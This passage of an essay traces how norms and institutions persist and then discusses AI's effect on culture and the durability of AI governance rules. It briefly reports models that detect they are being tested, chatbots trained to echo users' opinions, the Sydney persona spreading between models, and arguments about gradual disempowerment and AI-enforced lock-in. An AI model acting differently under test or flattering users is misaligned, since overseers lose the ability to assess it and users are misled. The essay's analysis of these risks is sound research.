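Every group cheated, and the central Kuba cheated somewhat more than the Lele. After adjusting for age, sex and year of survey, the difference is about 1.7 notes, but with so few people it could plausibly be anything from about a quarter of a note to three notes.

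In a second game, participants divided money between two envelopes in private and could pocket some of it first. Eight of the 80 Kuba did so, compared with 16 of the 419 others. The Kuba rate is more than twice as high, but only a few people account for the difference.

Lowes and colleagues explain the results with a model by the economist Guido Tabellini, in which parents care about how their children behave but not about why. Suppose preventing a child from cheating is worth 10 to a parent, and teaching the child to dislike cheating takes effort worth 3. Without courts, an untaught child cheats, so the teaching is worthwhile. If courts prevent four-fifths of that cheating, teaching prevents only the remaining fifth. That is worth 2, less than the effort of teaching, so the parent stops. The child then behaves well where the courts can reach, but still cheats when alone in a tent.

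A survey of parents fits this account. Kuba parents placed less importance than other parents on teaching obedience and respect for rules. The two groups did not differ significantly on values unrelated to rules, such as imagination.

The kingdom also ruled peoples who did not share the Lele's ancestry, and Lowes and colleagues find no extra cheating among their descendants. This does not fit easily with the theory that living under the kingdom's courts weakened the habit of following rules, since the courts should have had the same effect on them. Lowes and colleagues suggest that these peoples may have disliked cheating more to begin with, and so been more willing to join the kingdom. The study included fewer than 20 of their descendants, too few to settle the matter.

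### Why strong institutions could do both

In the two border studies, Becker and colleagues asked people what they thought of officials, while Lowes and colleagues observed what people did when no official could see them. A person may trust the courts because they catch cheats and, for the same reason, see little need to teach children not to cheat.

The two groups also live in different surroundings. People near the Habsburg border still deal with the local courts and police, which can renew or destroy their trust. The Kuba in Kananga had moved away from the institutions that once made self-restraint less necessary.

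If both findings are right, honest courts leave people willing to use courts, which should help whatever government comes next. But a community that has long relied on strong enforcement may cope badly if enforcement collapses, because parents have had less reason to teach their children to behave well without it.

Other thinkers expected states to teach self-restraint. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that state-building in early modern Europe led people to accept the rules as their own. International comparisons often find that well-governed countries have more law-abiding people, which seems to support him. Lowes and colleagues reply that the causation may run the other way, because people who already follow rules find it easier to build a state. They also acknowledge that they studied only one kingdom and that other kinds of state may have different effects.

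### Neighbours are not independent evidence

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly argues that many studies of this kind overlook the problem Galton raised about neighbouring peoples, and treat nearby places as though each were separate evidence.

A researcher might study 60 villages, ten in each of six valleys, and find a correlation of 0.5 between an ancient kingdom's rule and present-day trust. If the villages were independent, chance would produce a correlation that strong about once in 20,000 tries. But if villages in the same valley share the same history and modern attitudes, there are really only six independent cases, and chance would produce a correlation that strong about three times in ten.

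Kelly re-analysed more than two dozen published studies. He replaced the historical cause with random numbers that change gradually across the map, as rainfall or income might. In many cases the random numbers fitted the modern outcome better than the historical cause had. In a later paper he added simple controls for geographical trends, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

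Comparing people close to a border helps rule out a gradual trend, because such a trend changes little over a short distance. If the gap appears only at the true border, as the test with moved borders is meant to show, a gradual trend is a poor explanation. Studying people who have moved to the same city removes the influence of where they live now, but it does not make their homelands independent. Swedes and Norwegians in Chicago, for example, come from neighbouring countries with similar climates and much shared history.

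The Kuba study has this problem in an extreme form. Its best comparison involves 105 people, but they come from only two groups, on either side of one river. Anything else that happened to only one group over four centuries could account for the difference. Lowes and colleagues looked for such causes in income, geography, colonial investment and attitudes to the former president Mobutu, and found none that explained it. This makes other causes less likely, but they could check only those they had thought of and could measure.

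*Persistence* (2023), a critical review, replicates and extends the analysis of seven papers on how past events and values affect people's descendants. It concludes that together they provide "moderate evidence" of long-term effects that pass through parentage. This seems a fair verdict on the border studies too. None of this research can show how often norms last for centuries, because economists who look for traces of an old kingdom and find nothing are less likely to publish.

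### The lifespans of constitutions

Written constitutions are easier to date than norms. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates that half of national constitutions since 1789 last 18 years or less, and only 19 per cent reach 50 years. The median is close to the limit Thomas Jefferson recommended in 1789, when he wrote that every constitution should expire after 19 years so that the dead would not govern the living.

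Some constitutions must face a much lower risk of ending than others. If all had the same risk each year, and half were gone after 18 years, that risk would be 3.8 per cent a year. About 15 per cent would then last 50 years, slightly fewer than actually do, but only about one in 2,200 would last 200 years. Countries had adopted far fewer than 2,200 constitutions by the 1820s, yet the American one and the Norwegian one of 1814 are both still in force.

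Elkins and his colleagues find that constitutions last longer if many groups helped make them, if they are detailed, and if they are fairly easy to amend. Easy amendment resembles Benedict's decision to let monks rearrange the psalms. But its link to longevity is partly a matter of definition. Elkins and his colleagues count a change as an amendment if the people making it claim to follow the constitution's own procedure, and as a replacement if they do not. A flexible constitution can therefore change a great deal without ending.

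A constitution can formally stay in force after most of its content has been replaced. Hungary's communist constitution of 1949 formally lasted until the end of 2011, but parliament rewrote it in 1989 to allow free elections and a market economy. The changes were so thorough that Hungarians joked that the only surviving clause was the one naming Budapest as the capital. By contrast, the Dominican Republic has had more than 30 constitutions since 1844, largely because it used to issue a new one whenever it changed a few clauses.

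Practice can also change while the words stay the same. In 1896 the United States Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment, which promises equal protection of the laws, allowed racially segregated railway carriages. In 1954 it held that the same words forbade segregated public schools. Someone who dated the norm by its text would miss this change, which affected black families in states such as Kansas.

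### Do states weaken with age?

A state's risk of ending may rise with age, as a person's risk of dying does, or it may stay constant. In 2011 the mathematician Samuel Arbesman studied 41 ancient empires and found that their lifespans, which averaged about 220 years, fitted a constant risk. But in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), a study of hundreds of pre-modern states, Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that the risk rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off.

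A rising risk is surprising because in a mixture of strong and weak institutions the risk would normally fall, as the weak ones end first. Suppose that 500 fragile institutions halve in number every ten years, while 500 sturdy ones take a century to halve. About 3.7 per cent of the 1,000 will end in the first year. After 50 years most of the fragile ones have gone, and only about 0.9 per cent of the survivors end each year, even though no institution has become safer. Unless the records are misleading, a rising risk means that many states weakened considerably with age.

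Historical lists may leave out many short-lived states, since a kingdom that fell apart after five years probably left few inscriptions. If so, young states look safer than they were, and the risk of collapse seems to rise with age. Scheffer and colleagues suggest several reasons why states might really weaken as they age, including environmental damage and growing inequality, but lifespans alone are not enough to tell which of these was at work.

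Their definition of an ending is also broad. It includes conquest and collapse, but also a new dynasty taking over and leaving much of the government in place. The fall of the Ming dynasty in 1644 would count as an ending, for example, even though the Qing rulers who replaced it kept the examinations that selected officials, which continued with hardly an interruption until 1905.

### Remembering the survivors

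People tend to judge how long institutions last by the ones they know best, which are the survivors. Fifty years after the 1,000 imaginary institutions above were founded, about 96 per cent of the survivors are sturdy. Someone who studied only the survivors would conclude that institutions usually last for generations, and would never learn what the fragile half had in common.

To measure how long institutions last, researchers need to start from a list of everything founded, including the failures. *The corporate governance of Benedictine abbeys* (Katja Rost and colleagues, 2010) does this for abbeys in parts of southern Germany and Switzerland. The abbeys lasted almost 500 years on average, far longer than constitutions, and only about a quarter closed because of internal failings such as mismanagement.

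Abbeys had some advantages over constitutions because they chose and trained their members, while a constitution has to bind people who never agreed to it, including some who want to overthrow it. But selection and training could not protect an abbey from outsiders. Many abbeys that did not fail from within closed because Protestant rulers abolished them during the Reformation or governments seized their property around 1803.

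## What changes when AI systems transmit culture

A Benedictine novice learned from older monks and from a book that outlasted them. The book could not answer his questions or suggest what he should read next, but AI systems can do both. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses its title phrase for culture that machines generate or help to pass on. It argues that machines now affect variation by producing new ideas, transmission by being a source people learn from, and selection by influencing which ideas people come across and adopt.

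Brinkmann and colleagues expect AI to change cultural variation, transmission and selection. All three also changed in Europe between 1300 and 1600, when gunpowder from China added variation, the printing press changed transmission, and renewed interest in the classical world changed selection.

### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would have played its 37th move in the second game at about 1 in 10,000.

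AlphaGo studied records of human games before it practised against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovered strategies that people had already worked out, and found better ones. In Rogers's model, it was an individual learner, but it could play far more games than any person can in a lifetime.

Human players then learned from the programs. In a 2023 study that Brinkmann and colleagues describe, Minkyu Shin and others used a superhuman Go program to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of the players' decisions hardly changed until 2016, then rose sharply. Copying explains only part of the rise, because players also began to make moves that resembled neither earlier human play nor AlphaGo's innovations.

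The grader was a program of AlphaGo's type, so it may have overrated moves in that style. But these programs beat the best humans, so they are the best judges available. A more important limit is that a player can test a new opening alone and see the result within hours, as with a new tool, while nobody could test a society's inheritance rules alone or that quickly if they came from a machine.

People do not always keep what a machine discovers. In 2022, Levin Brinkmann and colleagues placed an algorithm in chains of people who learned a planning task from one another. The people immediately after the algorithm did better than they would have without it, but the gain soon disappeared down the chain, apparently because the algorithm's solutions went against human biases. In a 2025 experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues found that people did preserve a machine's strategy if it was hard to discover,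 possible to learn and clearly better than the alternatives.

### One teacher, millions of pupils

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns statistical patterns from a large amount of human text and uses them to produce new text. Someone who asks a chatbot how to prune an apple tree learns indirectly from gardeners who wrote about pruning. Unlike a book, the chatbot can answer a follow-up question. Brinkmann and colleagues think this could protect culture from chance losses, and mention efforts to revive dying languages. An institution might hope to preserve its values in the same way.

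The drawback is that when millions of people learn from one chatbot, they may all pick up the same mistake, as the Cistercians did by taking their chant melodies from Metz.

In an experiment published in 2025, Dhruv Agarwal and others asked 118 people from India and the United States to write short pieces on subjects such as a favourite food or festival. Some wrote alone, and others had a language model suggesting how to continue. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites this result along with several earlier ones. In one study, access to AI-generated ideas raised individual stories' creativity ratings but made the stories more alike. In another, people wrote with the help of a model that favoured one side of a debate, and the opinions they later reported shifted as well.

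Most such studies last a single session, so they show that a model can influence people but not whether the influence lasts. Evidence from outside the laboratory covers longer periods but mostly concerns vocabulary. Liapis and Panagopoulos report estimates that writers used language models to help produce at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 and, by the end of that year, about 14 per cent of the text in United Nations press releases.

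Speech may be changing too. In a 2025 version of a study that has not yet been peer-reviewed, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed about 740,000 hours of academic talks and podcasts. They found that words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release in November 2022. According to Liapis and Panagopoulos, the researchers also found that people adopt a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure. This makes it more likely that ChatGPT caused the change, but a speaker who says "delve" may have picked it up from a colleague. People can also change their vocabulary without changing their norms.

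Machines can also weaken a norm by taking over the situations in which people would have practised it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Hirokazu Shirado and others in which 300 people, working in pairs, drove robotic vehicles by remote control and repeatedly had to decide whether to give way. Without assistance, pairs tended to develop a habit of taking turns. Automatic braking made people more willing to give way, but automatic steering prevented the habit from forming, even after the researchers switched it off. The steering system avoided collisions for the drivers, so they had less need to reach an understanding with each other.

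### Choosing what people see

A recommender system decides which posts, films or products to show someone. One common method matches people with similar tastes. If two customers have bought the same film and album, and one of them also liked a certain book, the system suggests that book to the other. Such systems also suggest whom to follow. On Twitter, now called X, these suggestions mostly benefited users who were already popular. This resembles prestige bias, except that a program partly determines whom people follow.

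Companies often design these systems to keep people clicking, watching and replying. This favours content that provokes strong emotion or moral anger, and people who see a lot of anger may come to think others expect it of them. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that the influence is hard to measure, because users' choices affect what the system shows, which in turn affects their later choices.

Tiziano Piccardi and others separated the two in an experiment, published in 2025, with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American election campaign. For ten days, a browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or contempt for democracy, and moved them up or down the participants' feeds. On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.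 The change was small and may not have lasted, but the researchers assigned the feeds at random, so the order of the posts must have caused it.

People also select among machines' outputs. Companies ask people to rate a chatbot's answers, then train it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Raters may reward answers that are pleasant or familiar rather than true, so the chatbot can come to repeat users' opinions back to them. Human taste therefore influences machine culture, though not always in ways the raters would defend.

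### What models pass to one another

Effects among models are a separate matter, because a change that spreads from one program to another may never reach a human reader.

In a 2025 paper, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested whether language models can form a convention by themselves. In groups of 24 or more, two randomly chosen agents at a time each picked a name from a list, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent could see only its own recent encounters and was not told that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a shared name. They also favoured some names over others even when individual agents had no initial preference, so nobody could have predicted the outcome by testing one agent alone. A committed minority could switch a group to a different name, but the share needed varied widely between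 models.

Although the result shows that a shared practice can emerge among models without a human choosing it, it doesn't establish that they have norms in the full sense. An agent that picked the wrong name lost points under the researchers' rules, but no other agent disapproved or punished it.

In another 2025 study, Jérémy Perez and others used chains instead, with each model receiving a text, rewriting it and passing it on. The texts tended to drift towards particular levels of positivity, offensiveness and other properties, and the pull was stronger when the instructions left the models more freedom. Cultural attraction theory would predict this for learners with similar leanings, whether people or programs.

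Models can also lose rare material when developers train them on the output of earlier models, which researchers call *model collapse*. Suppose that one text in 1,000 mentions a certain custom, and each new model learns from 1,000 texts that the previous one produced. The chance that none of them mentions the custom is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and if that happens, no later model can recover it. Real training sets are far larger, so the risk is mainly to much rarer material. As Liapis and Panagopoulos note, other research finds that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the old texts and adding the new ones to them.

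The two kinds of effect occur together when people publish a model's writing and later models train on it. But Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that machine-written text can change human language even if no later model trains on it.

### A cultural technology or a new participant?

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that a large model is, like writing, print and libraries, a way for people to use information that other people have gathered, and that it is a mistake to think of it as a participant. Someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, as well as the workers who rated the chatbot's answers.

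They also compare models to markets and bureaucracies, which reduce a mass of detail to summaries people can use. A buyer who knows the price of wheat doesn't need to know about the harvest. Such summaries always leave something out. A language model, for example, tends to be less accurate about what is rare in its training data than about what is common.

The effects could still be large. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi repeat that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They also retell how dealers in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting it. The owners of grain elevators then mixed good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, and farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain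 how. The grading scheme affected who made money even though it had no intentions.

Something can have an influence without being a participant. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a few bots that behaved randomly helped groups of people coordinate. The bots were too simple to understand the task or the people.

The case for the technology view was stronger for the chatbots of 2023 than for present systems. Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents act on a changing world, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and set new goals, and they accept that an artificial system might one day do this. Since 2023, companies have trained language models extensively by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, somewhat as AlphaGo Zero trained on Go, so these models are no longer only summaries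 of what people have written. Agents built on them can work on a task for hours, test their work and change their plans, though a person or company usually sets the task.

James Evans, one of the four authors, now takes a position that leaves room for both views. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) still calls AI systems a cultural and social technology, but it also calls the same model both an instrument for reading culture and "a new actor rewriting it". Evans and his co-authors argue that culture becomes harder to forecast when the tools researchers use to measure it are also changing it.

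Some observations would help to decide between the two views.

| Observation | Result that favours the technology view | Result that favours the participant view |
|---|---|---|
| People stop rewarding or maintaining a practice that agents share | The agents drop it | New agents go on learning it from older ones |
| Agents face a problem that human writing does not cover | They recombine what people wrote, with poor results | They find a solution by testing and pass it on |
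| Researchers try to predict what a group of agents will settle on | The training data and instructions are enough | They also need to know how the agents have dealt with one another |
| Someone traces where an agent's goals came from | They lead back to a user or an owner | Some of them arose among the agents |

AlphaGo Zero found new solutions by testing, but only within a game whose rules people had set. The naming experiment somewhat supports the participant view on prediction. The other two rows matter most for norms. Short laboratory games cannot settle them because the researchers decide what earns points and when the game ends.

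If the technology view is right, the important questions are who owns the models and who benefits from them. Farrell and colleagues note that societies have built institutions to limit harm from earlier technologies, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. If agents also form and pass on their own practices, regulators will need to study groups of agents as well as individual products and their owners.

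### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Jan Kulveit and his colleagues take the participant view further. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden seizure of power, as AI systems gradually take over what people now do in each. The cultural part of the argument has four steps:

1. Ideas have always needed people to carry them.
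2. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them therefore tend to disappear, which limits the harm they can do.
3. AI systems can increasingly create, spread and choose ideas in place of people.
4. An idea that AI systems carry could therefore keep spreading however much it harmed people.

In his essay *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026), Kulveit illustrates the second step with a prophecy from southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse had a vision that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease was spreading at the time, which made the prophecy more believable. According to the essay, people killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved to death. As far as Kulveit can tell, nobody believes the prophecy today, and in his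 account the belief disappeared along with the community that held it.

Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could speed up cultural change. Societies have slowly learned to recognise spam and social media addiction, but they may not have time to develop such defences if programs can test thousands of versions of a message and keep the most effective. Hanson has a similar worry about maladaptive drift, but in his account people are still the only carriers of culture.

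### How strong was the old check?

The Xhosa case fits the second step less neatly than it seems to. The prophecy predicted that the dead would rise, and they did not. Some Xhosa had refused to kill their cattle from the start, and many believers lived through the famine. Millions of people speak Xhosa today. The belief disappeared at least partly because survivors could see that it was false, and that evidence would also count against the belief if a machine were spreading it.

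The check is also weak, since it did not save the 40,000 who starved. And it hardly affects an idea that harms only some members of a community. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries. The practice crippled women, but the families who followed it survived, and reformers and changing opinion ended it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the check was always imperfect and that people can also guide their culture deliberately. If deliberate reform removed many harmful norms in the past, losing the older check would matter less, as long as people could still carry out reforms.

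Even before computers, books made ideas less dependent on living people to pass them on. But storing an idea is not enough to keep people acting on it. Anyone can read about Nongqawuse's prophecy, yet nobody kills their cattle because of it. Unlike a book, a chatbot can also look for people who might be receptive to an idea and answer their doubts.

Suppose that each year, believers in a ruinous idea convert an average of 0.3 other people each, while 40 per cent of believers die or lose their faith. The number of believers then shrinks by a tenth each year until none are left. Now suppose that chatbots also convert 1,000 people a year, however many believers there are. The number of believers settles at 10,000, where 4,000 people leave each year, believers recruit 3,000 and chatbots recruit 1,000. The idea can then persist indefinitely, even though it ruins the people who believe it. If someone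 switches off the chatbots, the number of believers halves within seven years.

### Would people still choose what spreads?

The argument therefore depends on whether people would keep such systems running and keep listening to them. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of an idea that AI carries easily. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users shared their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts became part of the training data for later models. A short prompt can bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. But Sydney spread largely because it fascinated people, and companies now usually adjust their products to suppress it. A pattern can pass between models, but in this case people still did much of the spreading and made most of the choices about what to spread or suppress.

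AI systems also need chips and electricity, which people and their companies pay for. If an idea ruined all these customers, the machines spreading it would eventually stop running. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that AI labour may come to earn the money instead, so that the economy no longer depends on human workers or customers. The most extreme form of their cultural argument therefore depends on their economic argument. Even if the economic argument is wrong, people might make more art and stories than ever while having little influence on the wider culture, much as Indigenous cultures in North America are flourishing in some ways but remain marginal within modern states.

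Even now, people who choose from what a system offers don't necessarily decide what it offers. In a 2025 study, Smitha Milli and others compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured angry political posts, but users did not prefer the political posts it picked. People can also find it hard to leave a service that their friends and colleagues all use.

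Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, adds that people may not notice what they are losing. Someone without a job knows it, but culture shapes what people want, so a population whose tastes had changed to suit AI systems might feel content. This is possible but hard to test, because people's contentment would not show whether they had lost anything. One possible test is to have people take a break from a technology and then ask them again what they want. Hunt Allcott and others (2020) paid Americans to stay off Facebook for four weeks. Afterwards, when participants were free to return to their old habits, they used it less than before, which suggests that their earlier use was not a fixed preference.

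### Proposals to protect human participation

Sahoo proposes to measure human influence on culture and act before it falls too far. The index would combine four scores:

- how much of the widely consumed culture people create,
- how many of the decisions about what to distribute people make,
- how much people deal with one another rather than with AI,
- how diverse the culture that AI produces and selects is.

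Each country would choose the weight of each score. Suppose the four scores have equal weight and are 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, which gives an index of 0.6. If the second score falls to zero and the third rises to 1, the index is still 0.6, even though programs now decide everything people see. Sahoo would also require a review whenever any score fell by more than a set amount within a year, which would catch this case.

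Citizens' assemblies would set the limits, and their decisions would bind regulators. Members would be chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for minorities. Because the assemblies would meet in 18-month cycles, companies would need permission before releasing a new type of cultural application. An international body would coordinate the rules, since AI-generated content crosses borders easily.

No country has tried the proposed scheme as a whole. Its first difficulty is measurement. The estimate for biomedical abstracts covers thousands of texts together and cannot reliably show who wrote any one of them, and Brinkmann and colleagues doubt that everyone will adopt hidden marks that identify machine-made content. Citizens' assemblies have been tried, notably in Ireland, where one recommended changes to the abortion law before the 2018 referendum, but its advice did not bind parliament. An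 assembly that could refuse permission for new kinds of culture might also protect its members' existing tastes from changes that other people want.

Researchers could test parts of the scheme sooner. Han and colleagues suggest comparing recommender systems designed for engagement with ones designed for diversity. In the experiment on X, researchers altered what people saw for ten days without the company's help. They would have to follow people for much longer, and study the friends and children who learn from them, to find out whether a different ranking changes norms.

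## How stable institutions that govern advanced AI could be

Any institution that governs advanced AI, including Sahoo's citizens' assemblies, would have to keep its purpose after its first members left and while the AI systems it regulated kept changing. Some writers expect AI to make such institutions short-lived, and others think it could make them almost permanent.

### The argument that they are fragile

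The case for fragility has four premises:

1. *People uphold these institutions through conduct they have learned.* An inspector has to know which test results look suspicious, and a manager has to be willing to delay a profitable product.
2. *Newcomers learn this conduct from colleagues and written records.* An office can lose some of it whenever people leave.
3. *AI changes conditions faster than institutions replace their people or revise their rules.*
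4. *Rules and know-how that suited the old conditions stop working in the new ones.* People then ignore them, or rewrite them so often that the institution's purpose may change too.

Research on how people pass on skills and norms supports the first two premises. On the third, *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) estimates that AI systems adapt within milliseconds, people within days or weeks, and institutional rules within months or years. The figure for AI describes single steps of training, but most AI products change only when a company updates them, so the gap is smaller in practice. Companies still release models far more often than legislatures pass laws.

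If the third premise is right, staff turnover may not be the main danger. Suppose that each year a regulator loses a tenth of its staff and a third of what they know about AI goes out of date. After five years, 59 per cent of the original staff are still there, but only 13 per cent of what they knew at the start still holds. If they trained newcomers more carefully, they would mostly pass on outdated knowledge.

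The fourth premise holds for some rules but not others. A test for dangerous capabilities may become useless once models can detect that they are being tested, but a rule against inspectors owning shares in the companies they inspect makes sense whatever the technology.

### Four recent rules

The rule with the fullest public record is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, explains that the original September 2023 version set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

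Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, weakened that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi discusses criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says the new version drops the commitment to slow down or stop regardless of what others do. Anthropic now instead publishes detailed safety goals and reports that estimate the risks from its models.

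The other three rules are more recent or have yet to take full effect:

- *The White House accord.* On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.
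- *The EU AI Act's high-risk duties.* These cover uses such as screening job applicants. They were due to begin in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the European Union had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.
- *Illinois's audit law.* Illinois has made audits of AI developers a matter of state law, so a company cannot drop them simply by changing its own policy.

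| Rule | Who can change it | Who enforces it | What remains when staff leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Anthropic, with some oversight by a trust | The text, a dated list of changes and published risk reports |
| White House accord | The president and the companies | Nobody, in law | The signed text, and any auditors and committees the companies appoint |
| EU high-risk duties | The European Parliament and national governments, on a proposal from the European Commission | Mainly national regulators, once the duties begin | The law, and the offices that apply it |
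| Illinois's audit law | The state legislature and governor, while Congress could override it | State officials and courts | The law and the duty it creates |

Anthropic's trust is meant to protect the company's mission from commercial pressure. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint four of the seven directors. An April 2026 update also let the trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's published list of changes (2026).

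But all seven co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, could dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might use this power in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, each co-founder has held a stake worth more than $20 billion, so such a dispute could affect their wealth. Removing the trust is still harder than changing the policy.

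### Deliberate revision or failed transmission?

A rule can change because people decide to change it, or because newcomers never learn it properly. Better training and records can keep a rule from being forgotten, but they will not stop people who understand it from replacing it.

Anthropic deliberately weakened its pledge 29 months after the first version, under the same chief executive, and published its reasons. EU lawmakers also deliberately postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It is too early to know whether later officials will learn and apply the White House accord and the Illinois law.

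The closest thing to failed transmission in these cases is a few small lapses that Anthropic found when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting models to show what they could do, and in one area the tests did not establish the safety margin the policy required. As with the monks of Cîteaux, the lapses were visible because the rule was written down. Anthropic then changed both its conduct and the rule. It began to track gaps in its testing techniques, but it also extended the deadline to six months and acknowledged that it could not yet predict the margin with confidence.

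Anthropic has changed its policy often. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the ninth version in less than three years and the fifth in under five months. Many of the changes were small clarifications. More changes may follow. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that the company's share prospectus discusses possible policy updates to keep humans in control of AI development.

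Records let people follow such changes. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or significantly altered. A future employee or critic can compare the old goals with the new ones, though keeping a record does not oblige anyone to restore the old goals.

Anthropic's pledge to pause had a weakness that better training could not have fixed. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that continue. If institutions are equilibria, the pledge may have been unstable, because keeping it could leave Anthropic worse off unless others also paused. A law that binds every company would remove much of this disadvantage, but lawmakers may still fear falling behind other countries.

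People can also keep up a practice after weakening the rule that required it. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay and called for laws that would let regulators block dangerous training or releases. The delay suggests that caution at Anthropic did not depend entirely on the old pledge. But six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with an open-ended pause, and the company's leaders could have chosen not to delay.

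Ideas from a company's policy can also survive outside the company. GovAI says that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but largely lets them decide when the framework should make them stop. Safety frameworks have therefore spread further than the original promise to pause.

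These four cases prove little about how long AI institutions will last. The oldest is just over three years old. If a rule had the average risk of ending that Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's figures imply for constitutions, it would have an 89 per cent chance of lasting three years. With a quarter of that risk, it would have a 97 per cent chance, so three years is too short to tell the two apart. The cases also may not be typical, because they are prominent partly because people have been arguing about them. They do show that a rule can weaken quickly while the people who wrote it are still in charge.

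### The argument that AI could make institutions permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AI could remove the main reasons institutions lose their purpose. They assume that people have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

*Lock-in* here means an event that greatly narrows how some important feature of the future could turn out. Human extinction would be one example. Another would be a change after which all powerful groups held values from a narrow range and were very unlikely to adopt any others.

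Their argument has three steps.

Computers can preserve a record of values by comparing several copies, much as a newcomer can compare several teachers, but with far fewer mistakes. If each copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two of three independent copies are wrong is about 3 in a million. Keeping copies in many places also protects the record from fires and earthquakes.

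The founders of an institution could discuss its purpose at length with an AI system, which the institution could then keep and consult when a new question arose. This would store more than a text can, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. Such an institution might preserve a religion, a ban on certain weapons, or a rule that people should make decisions democratically.

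An institution could delegate its work to aligned AI. An AI system is *aligned* with a goal if it pursues that goal competently and any failures are honest mistakes, not attempts to defeat it. Human officials want money, status and safety as well as their institution's success. Finnveden and colleagues think designers could eventually build AI systems that pursue the institution's goal much more consistently. The designers could test these systems in thousands of simulated crises and perhaps examine their reasoning directly.

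An institution that controlled most of the world's military and economic power could use aligned AI to watch for rebellions and rival powers. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022, renting processors with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. If prices fell and AI made the world much richer, even constant surveillance of everyone might become affordable. Natural disasters would be a smaller threat, since AI systems do not need crops. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ruining civilisation this century, which is a rate of about once in a million years.

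Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society could last that long by giving up growth and new technology.

They claim only that this would be *feasible*. Their most extreme conclusion assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution, and that the institution invests heavily in stability. People might never agree, or might not want to.

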